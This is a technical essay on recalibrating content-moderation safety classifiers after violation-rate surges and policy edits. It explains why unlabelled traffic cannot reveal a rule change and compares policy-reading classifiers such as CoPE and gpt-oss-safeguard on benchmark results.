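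Because the multiplier is a ratio, it is sensitive to errors in the old rate. The operator may know that the rate rose by two points, but not whether it went from 0.7% to 2.7% or from 1.3% to 3.3%. The multiplier is 3.9 in the first case and 2.6 in the second, so a flagged message's adjusted score would be 69% or 60%.

### Thresholds and the cost of errors

Suppose the service sends flagged messages to reviewers and is considering whether to block them automatically instead. If a message has probability s of being violating, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it up has an expected cost of s × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when s is above

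threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This expression does not include the violation rate, so if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 at any rate, provided that the scores are calibrated for current traffic. On a normal day, a flagged message has a 36% chance of being violating, which is below the threshold, so it should stay up until a reviewer has seen it. Blocking all flagged messages would stop 900 violations but wrongly block 1,570 other messages. During the surge, the corrected score is 64%, which is above the threshold, so flagged messages should be blocked. This would stop 2,700 violations and wrongly block 1,538 other messages.

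An operator who leaves the scores uncorrected has to move the threshold instead. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the rule for when wrongly blocking a message is as bad as wrongly allowing one. If r is the old ratio of violating to allowed messages and r′ is the new one, the threshold becomes r ÷ (r + r′). For the surge, that is 0.0101 ÷ (0.0101 + 0.0309) = 0.25. Blocking uncorrected scores above 0.25 blocks the same messages as blocking corrected scores above 0.5. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, adjusted the threshold using estimated rates for test sets in which one class made up between 1% and 99%.

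Correcting the scores is usually simpler, since one corrected score can serve several thresholds. For instance, if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on corrected scores would stay at 0.1, while the threshold on uncorrected scores would have to drop from 0.1 to 0.035 when the surge began.

The operator may not need good calibration everywhere. Flores and colleagues observe that for a single known threshold, each score only needs to be on the same side of the threshold as the true probability of a violation. When the violation rate is uncertain, the scores need to be accurate across the range of possible thresholds. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the rate is between 1% and 3%, that range runs from 0.25 to 0.5 on the uncorrected scale. A message that scores outside it gets the same decision at any of these rates.

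The threshold on calibrated scores can still change because of limited reviewer capacity or a change in how much harm errors do. A team that can read only 2,500 messages a day has to raise its threshold in the surge, however harmful each kind of error is. If a policy edit adds violations that are less harmful to miss than threats, the average miss does less harm and the threshold should rise.

### One target rate, many possible corrections

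So far the operator has known that the change was a base-rate shift. Often they know only the new rate, perhaps from a small audit, and have some unlabelled traffic. Matching the average score to the new rate isn't enough to show that a correction is right, because very different corrections give the same average. In the surge, the average is 3% if flagged messages are scored at 64% and the rest at 0.31%, if they are scored at 50% and 0.92%, or if every message is scored at 3%.

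Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies this problem for banks, which know their borrowers' credit scores and have an estimate of the overall default rate but don't yet know who will default. He compares corrections partly by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a safety classifier, this is the probability that a randomly chosen violating message scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for uninformative scores. With only two scores, flagged and unflagged, the classifier in the running example has an AUC of 0.94.

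Computing AUC normally requires labels. But if the corrected scores are treated as true probabilities, they determine how violating and allowed messages are distributed over the scores, and an AUC can be calculated from those distributions. Correcting the scores therefore implicitly assumes how well the classifier ranks the new traffic.

Tasche's corrections differ in what they assume about the shift:

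- Capped scaling multiplies every probability by the same number and cuts off anything above 1. The cut-off can make the classifier look certain about its highest-scoring items, which raises the implied AUC.
- Prior correction is the formula above. If the change really is a base-rate shift, it leaves the AUC as it was. Banks like it because no score can reach 1.
- Factorizable joint shift allows the mix of content and the mix of labels to change together, as long as the combined change is one factor that depends on the content times another that depends on the label. In practice, it multiplies all odds by whatever constant makes the scores average to the target.
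- Covariate shift with posterior drift assumes only that the new probability is a strictly increasing function of the old one. An item that was more likely than another to be positive still is, but by how much can change.

Posterior drift allows infinitely many functions, so Tasche restricts them to families with two parameters. The logistic version multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b. Setting a to 1 multiplies the odds by a constant, as in prior correction or factorizable joint shift. A smaller a pulls high and low scores closer together.

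Quasi moment matching chooses the two unknowns, a and b, so that the scores average to the target rate and the implied AUC equals the old AUC. Tasche argues that it is plausible to hold the AUC constant because, unlike the variance of the scores, the AUC doesn't depend on how common the positive class is. He also warns that the two conditions may have no solution, or more than one.

His worked example uses a score with 17 grades, about as many as the major credit rating agencies use. The default rate rises from 1% to 5%, while the average grade falls from 6.4 to 4.8. He deliberately made the old and new score distributions very different.

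| Correction | Average corrected probability | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (old data) | 1.0% | 0.802 |
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 |
| Prior correction | 6.0% | 0.930 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.932 |
| Platt scaling with matched AUC | 5.0% | 0.802 |
| Logistic posterior drift | 5.0% | 0.803 |
| Normal posterior drift | 5.0% | 0.802 |
| Matching based on the shape of the ROC curve | 4.9% | 0.799 |
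| The same with two parameters | 5.0% | 0.802 |

Only prior correction clearly misses the target. It overshoots because the change is not a base-rate shift, since no mixture of the old score distributions for defaulters and non-defaulters could have produced the new distribution. The other methods all give results at or near 5%, but the implied AUC ranges from 0.80 to 0.95.

For a bank, the choice affects how much capital it must hold, and steep corrections with a high AUC can understate that requirement. Tasche therefore favours the methods that match the AUC. On a platform that automatically blocks only messages scoring above 0.9, a steeper correction also tends to result in more blocked messages.

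The example doesn't establish which correction is right, because Tasche fixed the new score distribution and default rate but not which borrowers default. The last five methods keep the AUC near 0.80 because he designed them to.

### The same corrections after a policy edit

The running example, in which the edited policy bans dehumanising comparisons as well as threats, has a true answer. The next table applies three of the corrections to the two scores, assuming the operator knows from an audit that the new violation rate is 3%.

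| | Flagged messages | Other messages | Average | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violating share | 61% | 1.54% | 3.0% | 0.745 |
| Prior correction | 64% | 0.31% | 1.9% | 0.914 |
| Capped scaling | 100% | 0.54% | 3.0% | 0.912 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 84% | 0.94% | 3.0% | 0.845 |

Prior correction's scores are close to correct for flagged messages, though only by coincidence, and are a fifth of what they should be for the rest. They average 1.9% instead of 3%, a mismatch that is a useful warning that the change was not a base-rate shift. The scores from capped scaling and factorizable joint shift do average 3%, so they give no such warning, even though they are wrong for both groups.

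All three underestimate the number of violations among the unflagged messages. They assume that the new violations mostly get high scores, as the old ones did, but the classifier misses 1,400 of the 2,000 comparisons that the edit turned into violations. Keeping the AUC at its old value of 0.942 isn't possible either. If 3% of messages are violating and the classifier flags only 2.47%, the AUC can be at most 0.912.

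The logistic version of posterior drift includes the right correction, with a = 0.73 and b = 0.84. But the operator has only the violation rate, which is not enough to determine both a and b. To find them, the operator also needs messages labelled under the new rules.

Even the right map from old scores to new ones corrects them only on average. Tasche notes that such a map assumes the old probability captures everything the content reveals about the new label, and he suspects this is true less often than one would hope. The assumption fails here because a comparison to vermin and a friendly greeting may both have scored near zero under the old policy, and no function of the score can separate them.

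### How many labels recalibration needs

The corrections above start from scores calibrated on the old traffic. A simple way to calibrate them is to group labelled messages by score into bins of equal count, then replace each score with the share of messages in its bin that are violating. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) worked out how many bins to use.

Using more bins leaves fewer labels in each, which makes each bin's violating share noisier, but using too few gives the same score to messages that deserve different ones. With a single bin, every message gets the overall violation rate, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to block. Sun and colleagues measure both problems as squared errors. For B bins and n labels, the error from noise grows roughly as B ÷ n and the error from grouping different messages together shrinks as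 1 ÷ B², so the total is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. With eight times as many labels, the best number of bins doubles and the total error falls to about a quarter.

Sun and colleagues show that, after a base-rate shift, the best map for the new traffic is the best map for the old traffic followed by prior correction. The operator can therefore fit the bins on the old labels, which may be plentiful, and use the new labels only to estimate the new violation rate. With this approach, reducing the error caused by a shortage of new labels to a hundredth takes about 100 times as many of them, compared with about 1,000 times as many when refitting the bins on new labels alone.

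They simulated a drop in the share of positives from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. The total squared error was:

| Approach | Error |
|---|---|
| Bins fitted to old labels only | 0.019 |
| Bins fitted to new labels only | 0.051 |
| Prior correction of the raw scores | 0.026 |
| Bins fitted to old labels, then prior correction | 0.0034 |

The bins fitted to 100 new labels were fairly well calibrated, but there were so few bins that nearly all of the error came from lumping. The raw scores kept all their detail but had never been calibrated.

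These numbers are too optimistic for content moderation, where the positive class is much rarer. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove requires more old labels as the rarer class shrinks. At a violation rate of 1%, with ten bins and 90% confidence, it requires at least 160,000 old labels, plus about 4,600 new ones if the new rate is 3%. Recalibration may well work with fewer, since such bounds are conservative. Equal-sized bins are also a poor fit for the running example. The top bin of ten would mix the 2.47% of messages that the classifier flags with three times as many that it doesn't, and the operator sets thresholds in this part of the scale.

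### Fitting a temperature without new labels

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, go a step further and recalibrate on new traffic for which there are no labels at all. Their method first estimates how badly calibrated the classifier is. For each bin of scores, it needs the share of new messages that are violating, which under base-rate shift is

violating share = (new rate ÷ old rate) × share of old traffic that is violating and in the bin ÷ share of new traffic in the bin

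The ratio of rates comes from an estimator like those in the previous section, the middle term from the old labels, and the last term from unlabeled new traffic. For flagged messages in the surge, the formula gives 3 × 0.90% ÷ 4.24% = 64%, the same answer as prior correction. LaSCal compares this share with the average score in each bin, adds up the gaps over all bins and categories, and picks the temperature that minimizes the total.

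The estimated error stayed close to the true error on images of lymph node tissue, even when the share of images with tumours rose from a sixth to four fifths. The estimate needed roughly 4,000 samples to be accurate and tended to be too high with fewer. Popordanoska and colleagues note that the estimated ratios, and therefore the method, can be unreliable when a category is rare.

They then compared LaSCal with seven alternatives, including leaving the scores unchanged, on four datasets of images and product reviews. LaSCal had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 categories, with 5.9 against 25.1 for the next-best method. It came a close second on the product reviews and the wildlife photographs, and third on CIFAR-10. The bias-corrected EM method of Alexandari and colleagues had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 and the reviews. The CIFAR-100 result is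 somewhat suspect because, as Popordanoska and colleagues noticed, LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than the other methods' temperatures. A very high temperature gives all categories nearly the same score, and on a test set with 100 equally common categories, scores of about 1% each are well calibrated but barely distinguish one category from another.

Temperature scaling is also unsuitable for the surge because it divides the log-odds by a constant, whereas prior correction adds a constant to them. With two categories, no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so LaSCal could not raise a flagged message's score from 36% to 64%. Some of the classifier's decisions should change after a large change in the violation rate, although Popordanoska and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method leaves those decisions unchanged.

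An independent comparison in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) supports this. It simulated base-rate shifts on ten datasets, with four types of classifier each, and ranked 16 methods. LaSCal had the best average rank of the four purpose-built calibration methods, at 7.1. EM did better, at 5.7, or 5.5 with bias-corrected calibration first. DMCal, a new method of Moreo's, also did better, at 5.8. It finds the mixture of old score distributions that best fits the new traffic, then uses it to calculate the violating share in each bin. Both EM and DMCal in effect apply prior correction with an estimated rate.

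Moreo's test sets had only 250 items each, far fewer than the 4,000 that LaSCal seems to need, so the comparison may understate how well LaSCal works. LaSCal did better where the original scores were poor. With naive Bayes, which is notorious for badly calibrated scores, it had a lower error than plain EM on nine of the ten datasets. When Moreo instead simulated covariate shift, using reviews from different websites, LaSCal became unstable as the shift grew, and EM no longer performed best.

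## Why unlabelled traffic does not reveal a change of rules

The estimators in the last two sections all respond to a change in the traffic, such as a higher flag rate. But when the messaging service bans dehumanising comparisons, people send the same kinds of messages on the first day of the new policy as they did the day before. The classifier computes each score from the message alone, so the distribution of scores stays the same too. Therefore no method can detect the change of rules from unlabelled messages and their scores, however large the sample.

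### The proof

Suppose an analyst receives a batch of messages with their scores. The batch comes either from the last day of the old policy or from the first day of the new one, and the analyst has to work out which. They may count flags, run a two-sample test or train a neural network to spot drift. Whatever they do, their answer depends only on the messages and scores, and perhaps on some coin flips. Since these have the same distribution on both days, the analyst answers "new policy" with the same probability on both. Call it a. If the two days are equally likely, the probability of a wrong answer is

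½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

The first term covers false alarms under the old policy, and the second covers misses under the new one. The analyst does exactly as well as someone tossing a coin. Similarly, an alarm that goes off on 1% of ordinary days has a 1% chance of going off on the day the policy is edited.

In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove that unlabelled images do not reveal a change of rules to image classifiers whose categories or policies change over time. In one example, a factory tightens its definition of a defective part, so identical photographs need different labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are suddenly swapped. A learner that sees only the photographs cannot detect the change, even though every label is now wrong.

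Collecting more unlabelled traffic doesn't help detect a change of rules. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate of how common each kind of input is, but doesn't show which labelling rule applies.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the experiment on 1.37 million loans from 11 years of Lending Club data. Four monitors tracked the input features, the scores, and the entropy and confidence of the predictions. When Solozobov altered the features, the monitors responded strongly. The population stability index, a common measure of drift, rose by up to 1.84, and practitioners often set the alarm level at 0.2. When Solozobov altered only the labels, none of the four monitors changed in any time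 window. This result was guaranteed because the monitors received the same inputs both times, so the experiment is better seen as a check on the software than as evidence for the theorem.

The theorem assumes that traffic stays the same, but people may react to a new rule. If they send fewer comparisons after the ban, the flag rate will fall slightly and a drift monitor may detect the drop. But the monitor would respond the same way if the topic had dropped out of the news. The proof covers only messages and scores. Appeals and reviewers' decisions depend on the policy, so they can provide information about it.

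### Accuracy is as hard to identify as the labels

An operator might hope that unlabelled traffic can at least show whether the classifier's overall accuracy has dropped, even if it can't reveal each message's new label.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled traffic is no easier than identifying the new labelling rule, P(y|x). They assume that the operator knows the old joint distribution P(x, y) and the new distribution of content P(x) perfectly. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new traffic is identifiable if and only if these two distributions determine the new P(y|x) uniquely (Proposition 1).

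If only one labelling function fits the facts, anyone can use it to calculate the accuracy of any classifier. Now suppose that two functions fit, and that a classifier gives the first function's label to every message on which they differ. This classifier is more accurate if the first function is the true one than if the second is, but the operator's data are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot use them to determine its accuracy.

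The proposition concerns classifiers in general, and a particular classifier may happen to make as many errors after a rule change as before. If the messaging service's classifier flagged half of the comparisons instead of 30%, the edit would turn 1,000 false positives into correct flags and 1,000 correctly ignored messages into misses. The number of errors would stay the same, but the operator couldn't tell that from the traffic.

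Garg and colleagues draw the corollary that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, even when the traffic visibly changes. They illustrate it with two bell curves. Suppose each message has a single feature x, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for allowed messages and on 2 for violating messages, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common in the labelled data. The new traffic mixes the same two curves in proportions of 20% and 80%.

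If this is a base-rate shift, 80% of the new messages violate the rules. If it is a covariate shift, messages with a high x have become more common, but a message with a given x is as likely to violate the rules as before, so 66.5% of the new messages do. A classifier that flags nothing therefore has an error rate of 80% in the first case and 66.5% in the second, and the unlabelled data fit both explanations perfectly. In the surge in threats, the same flag rate similarly led to estimates of both 3% and 1.64%.

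Garg and colleagues' claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier is slightly too strong. A classifier that flags everything above 1, halfway between the curves, has an error rate of 15.9% under both. The proof seems to have a sign wrong in one term. The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose error rates differ under the two assumptions.

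### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which often works well when the content changes and the rules do not. It has three steps:

1. On old labelled data, measure the classifier's error rate.
2. Find the confidence level t such that the share of old messages with confidence below t equals that error rate. Confidence here is the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred answer, or a related measure based on entropy.
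3. On new traffic, report the share of messages with confidence below t as the new error rate.

The idea is that unfamiliar content tends to make a classifier both less confident and less accurate. On naturally occurring variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the better version of ATC produced estimates of accuracy that were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for older methods. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, ATC was off by about 7 points and the older methods by 11 to 17. ATC did much worse on photographs of subtypes the classifier had never seen, such as new kinds of objects within a familiar category, with errors of up to about 20 points.

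After the policy edit, ATC has to report that nothing has happened. Under the old policy the messaging service's classifier made 1,570 false positives and missed 100 threats, an error rate of 1.67%. The operator sets t so that 1.67% of messages fall below it. The next day the messages and the classifier's confidence in them have the same distribution, so 1.67% fall below t again. But there are now 970 false positives and 1,500 misses, and the true error rate is 2.47%. (It equals the flag rate by coincidence, because at a recall of 50% the classifier misses as many violations as it catches.)

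The older methods in the comparison fail in the same way. One averages the classifier's confidence, another takes the difference between average confidence on old and new traffic, and a third measures how often two separately trained models disagree. None of these quantities changes when only the policy changes. Importance weighting is meant to give more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, but in this case it gives every example a weight of 1.

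### Calibration, violation rate and accuracy

The operator could also try a detour, for example by estimating the new violation rate first and using it to recalibrate the scores. Moreo proves that such detours can't get around the problem. For a classifier with two categories, a perfect tool for any one of three tasks (calibrating scores, estimating the violation rate and predicting accuracy) would also solve the other two:

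- With a perfect calibrator, the average calibrated score is the violation rate. To get accuracy, calibrate the flagged and unflagged messages separately. The average score of the flagged ones is then the share of flags that are correct, and one minus the average score of the others is the share that the classifier was right to leave alone.
- A perfect estimator of the violation rate becomes a calibrator if the operator applies it separately to the messages at each score. Each result is the calibrated value for that score.
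- A perfect predictor of accuracy gives the violation rate if the operator applies it to flagged and unflagged messages separately. After the edit, it would find that the classifier is right about 60.7% of flagged messages and 98.46% of the others. The violation rate is then 0.607 × 2.47% + 0.0154 × 97.53% = 3.0%.

A solution to any one of the three tasks would yield solutions to the other two, so if one is impossible, all three are. After a pure rule change, all three are impossible without information about the new labels. Moreo's experiments cover only covariate shift and base-rate shift, not rule changes, but the proofs don't depend on the kind of shift.

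The tools in these proofs have to work on any batch, including one of only flagged messages. A single audit of all traffic is much weaker, because many different sets of scores average to the same violation rate.

### What base-rate methods report after the edit

The running example has a known answer, so it shows how far off the operator would be. The estimates in the table use old labels and the new, unlabelled traffic.

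| | Before the edit | Estimate after the edit | Truth after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Violating share of flagged messages | 36% | 36% | 61% |
| Violating share of other messages | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.54% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Error rate (from ATC) | 1.67% | 1.67% | 2.47% |

Adjusted classify and count still returns 1.0%, because the flag rate is still 2.47%. Expectation-maximisation starts from the old rate of 1% and stops at once, because the scores still average 1%. Because the estimated rate equals the old one, prior correction multiplies all odds by 1. LaSCal's estimate of the calibration error is zero for the same reason, which leaves LaSCal with nothing to minimise.

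The agreement among these methods is no evidence that the rules are unchanged, because they all rely on the same unchanged traffic. An operator who runs several of them as a cross-check could easily be falsely reassured.

An audit that finds the true rate of 3% corrects the first row, but prior correction still gives unflagged messages a 0.31% probability of being violations, when the correct figure is 1.54%. The operator would expect about 300 missed violations a day instead of 1,500, and a recall of 84% instead of 50%.

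The corrected scores average 1.9%, which conflicts with the audit, but the operator can notice the conflict only because the audit used labels made under the new rules.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The impossibility results all apply when no further assumptions are made. Under base-rate shift or covariate shift, for example, the new traffic does determine the new labels. An operator might therefore look for a weaker assumption that a policy edit satisfies and that still makes the labels identifiable.

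An assumption makes the labels identifiable if only one joint distribution of content and labels is compatible with both the assumption and the new traffic. Most assumptions about shift allow for the possibility that nothing has changed. If the traffic is the same as before, the old joint distribution is compatible with both, and if the assumption makes the labels identifiable, no other distribution is. Any method based on such an assumption will then conclude that the labels are the same, even if the rules have changed. To reach the right answer when the rules change but the traffic does not, the operator needs an assumption that rules out "no change".

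Sparse joint shift is one of the most flexible assumptions available. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) allow the labels and a few features to change together, but require the remaining features to keep the same distribution among items that share a label and the same values of the shifted features. In their example, a company's customers start leaving more often in some states and less often in others, while departing customers in any given state look the same as before.

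In a test on Covid-19 data, Chen and colleagues simulated a variant that raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. Their method estimated that a classifier's accuracy had changed by 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. Black Box Shift Estimation, which assumes a base-rate shift, gave 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6.

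For a policy edit, the natural feature to treat as shifted is whether a message contains a dehumanising comparison. Sparse joint shift then requires that violating comparisons look the same before and after the edit, but no comparison violated the old policy. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) excludes such cases by assuming that whatever was impossible in the old data is still impossible in the new.

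Real labels are less clear-cut, so suppose that reviewers marked 5% of comparisons as violating under the old policy and mark 95% under the new one. Whether the assumption can help now depends on the other features of a comparison, such as its wording or length:

- If they helped to predict the old label, a theorem of Tasche's applies. When the traffic is unchanged, sparse joint shift implies that P(y|x) is unchanged too. The edit did change P(y|x), so it can't be a sparse joint shift.
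- If they are irrelevant to the label both before and after, the edit does count as a sparse joint shift. But Chen and colleagues can identify the new labels only if the remaining features differ enough between the classes, and here they don't differ at all.

The operator cannot recover the new labels in either case. Chen and colleagues note that when the features have the same distribution before and after, a method that uses only features should estimate no change in performance, although the real change could be of any size.

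### How much the error rate can move

When the policy changes, any classifier's overall error rate can change by at most the share of messages that the old and new policies label differently.

To see why, go through the traffic message by message. If a message keeps its label, the classifier's decision on it is right or wrong exactly as before. If the label changes, a right decision becomes wrong and a wrong one becomes right. So

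change in error rate = share of traffic that changed label and was right before − share that changed label and was wrong before

Both shares are at least zero and they add up to the share of changed items, so the difference can't exceed that share in either direction. Garg and colleagues use the same step in their proof when they write the difference between two error rates as a sum over the inputs on which the two labellings differ. If labels are probabilities, the average absolute change in the probability of "violating" replaces the share of changed items.

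In the running example, under the old rules, the classifier correctly left 1,400 comparisons unflagged and wrongly flagged 600. The error rate rises by 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 points, from 1.67% to 2.47%. This increase is well within the 2-point limit.

Reporting only this would be misleading, because recall falls from 90% to 50%. The guarantee limits new errors as a share of all traffic, while recall is measured only on violating messages, which make up 3% of traffic.

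Suppose the operator knows that the edit moved exactly 2,000 messages a day from allowed to violating, but not how many of them the classifier flags. That number could be anything from zero to 1,570, the number of flags that were false positives under the old policy. The unlabelled traffic is therefore compatible with recall anywhere from 30% to 82% and precision anywhere from 36% to 100%.

The guarantee is even less useful for rare violations. If 0.002% of traffic breaks a rule, and an edit to the rule doubles this share by banning content the classifier never flags, recall halves but the error rate rises by only 0.002 percentage points.

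Lamaakal and colleagues measure changed and unchanged items separately in their benchmark, which is more informative than a single average. In the running example, accuracy on changed items falls from 70% to 30%, because the classifier still allows 70% of comparisons, which the new rule prohibits. Accuracy on everything else stays at 98.9%. The average over all messages barely shows the fall because there are 49 unchanged messages for each changed one.

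### What the operator knows besides the traffic

The theorems describe an observer who has only old labels and new traffic. The operator of a real service also has both versions of the policy and knows when the new one took effect, usually because the same company wrote it.

The messaging service knows the date its rules changed, so it does not need to infer the change from flag rates. The date also separates the labels reviewers made under the old policy from those they made under the new one, if they all switched on time. An operator who pooled the two sets would fit a single calibration curve to labels based on two different definitions of unacceptable content.

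The statistical methods lack an assumption that rules out "no change", and the two texts supply one. They show that labels change only from allowed to violating, and only for dehumanising comparisons. The old labels for threats and for most harmless messages are still correct, and the classifier still catches 90% of threats.

Lamaakal and colleagues distinguish between what changed in a definition and where the boundary moved. A written rule can introduce a new distinction, but it rarely settles which side every image falls on. A few labelled examples can show where the boundary lies near them, but they reveal little about what the new categories mean. The researchers therefore give their system both the old and new definitions and a small set of examples labelled under the new one.

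The messaging service's operator does not know how many dehumanising comparisons people send or what share of them the classifier flags. If it knew that these numbers were 2,000 and 30%, it could calculate the new violation rate, precision and recall, and the share of messages at each score that violate the new rule. Both numbers are statistics of the unlabelled traffic, but to obtain them, a person or a model has to read messages and recognise the dehumanising comparisons that the new rule covers.

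## Classifiers that read the policy text

An ordinary safety classifier stores the old policy in its weights, as the patterns that best separated messages reviewers had marked as violating from the rest. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives the policy text along with each message and judges whether the message violates the policy. When the policy changes, the operator replaces the text without retraining the model.

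The operator can run one day's traffic through the model twice, once with each version of the policy, and see which verdicts change. This was impossible with classifiers that scored the message alone. The changed verdicts show how the model interprets the edit, but not whether that interpretation is correct. Suppose that 3,000 of a day's 100,000 messages violate the new policy. Under the old policy the model flags 900 threats and 970 harmless messages, and the new ban on dehumanising comparisons adds 1,300 flags, bringing the flag rate to 3.17%. If all 1,300 are comparisons, recall is 73% and precision is 69%. If only 300 are comparisons and the other 1,000 are innocent messages about pest control, recall is 40% and precision is 38% at the same flag rate.

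### Training on policies that disagree

Language models pick up common opinions about what is offensive, and they may apply those opinions instead of the policy they are given. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a 9-billion-parameter model they trained to prevent this. It takes a policy and a text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

The team calls its method contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. For each of seven harm areas, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they also wrote three to five variants of each policy with minor changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. Those areas each have 15 to 25 policies, which often give the same text different labels.

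In the running example, the same comparison to vermin would appear in the training data labeled as violating under one policy and as allowed under another. A model that has learned only that such comparisons are offensive gets one of the two wrong. It has to use the policy to get both right.

This works only if the policy determines the label. Under a vague ban on "offensive content", a model could do well by guessing what most people dislike. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore require policies on which independent readers agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here with one reader's labels treated as the truth. They measured how well an automated labeller agreed with itself under two wordings of each policy, although they present the result as agreement among people. They also excluded rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its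 author intended. Many real rules would probably fail these tests, including Anthropic's restrictions on deceptive campaigns.

The team tested the model on texts and policy variants that it had not seen in training:

| Harm area | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (public Ethos dataset) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
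| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE was weaker on harassment, with 69% precision and 78% recall. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, had no false positives but caught only 17% of violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether their harassment data were inconsistent or the subject is inherently difficult. They give no figures for the other two areas, violent threats and drug sales.

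Both lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released CoPE, and most of the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. On Ethos, which other researchers built, CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappears. The unseen policies were also variants of the ones used in training, so the results provide little evidence of how CoPE would apply a rule on a new subject.

### Reasoning from the policy

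OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy before it answers. OpenAI released it with public weights in October 2025, in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them.

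| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 in thinking mode | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (general model) | 32.1% |

The last two rows are the general models that OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard versions, so the extra training added 11 to 14 points. The low absolute numbers partly reflect the strict scoring. If a test used ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.

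On two older datasets with simpler tasks, the safeguard models beat the general models they came from by only 2 to 4 points of F1. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. After a policy edit, though, an operator doesn't yet have that many labels under the new rules. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach for cases like this, where harms are evolving or there are too few samples to train on.

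OpenAI has since added policies for gpt-oss-safeguard rather than changing the model. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), published in March, provides a set of teen safety rules written as prompts for it. Other developers have produced smaller models that read policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one with 4 billion parameters that scored an F1 of 88.2 on a test that supplies the policies with the content. It beat the other dedicated safety models tested, including gpt-oss-safeguard, and came just behind Gemma-4-26B, a far larger general model, which scored 88.8. A different 4-billion-parameter model, also called *AdaGuard* (2026), reached 89.3% accuracy on its developers' own test of 1,000 examples.

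### Whether decisions follow the policy

A model that ignores the policy can still have high accuracy and F1 if most content gets the same label under most policies. Song and colleagues built their image test set, PolicyShiftBench, to prevent this. It pairs each of its 265 images with an average of seven or eight different sets of policies, for a total of 2,000 instances.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of instances that have the same image and risk category but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both instances correctly. The score is the share of correct pairs for each image and category, averaged over all such combinations. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both instances in a pair, so it scores 0.

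| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

About half of the instances are violating, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of 0. Random guessing would give about 50 and 25. The first three models in the table are specialised safety models, and they do far worse than random guessing on flips because they tend to make the same decision about an image under both policies. General models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash adapt better, but get only about half of the flips right.

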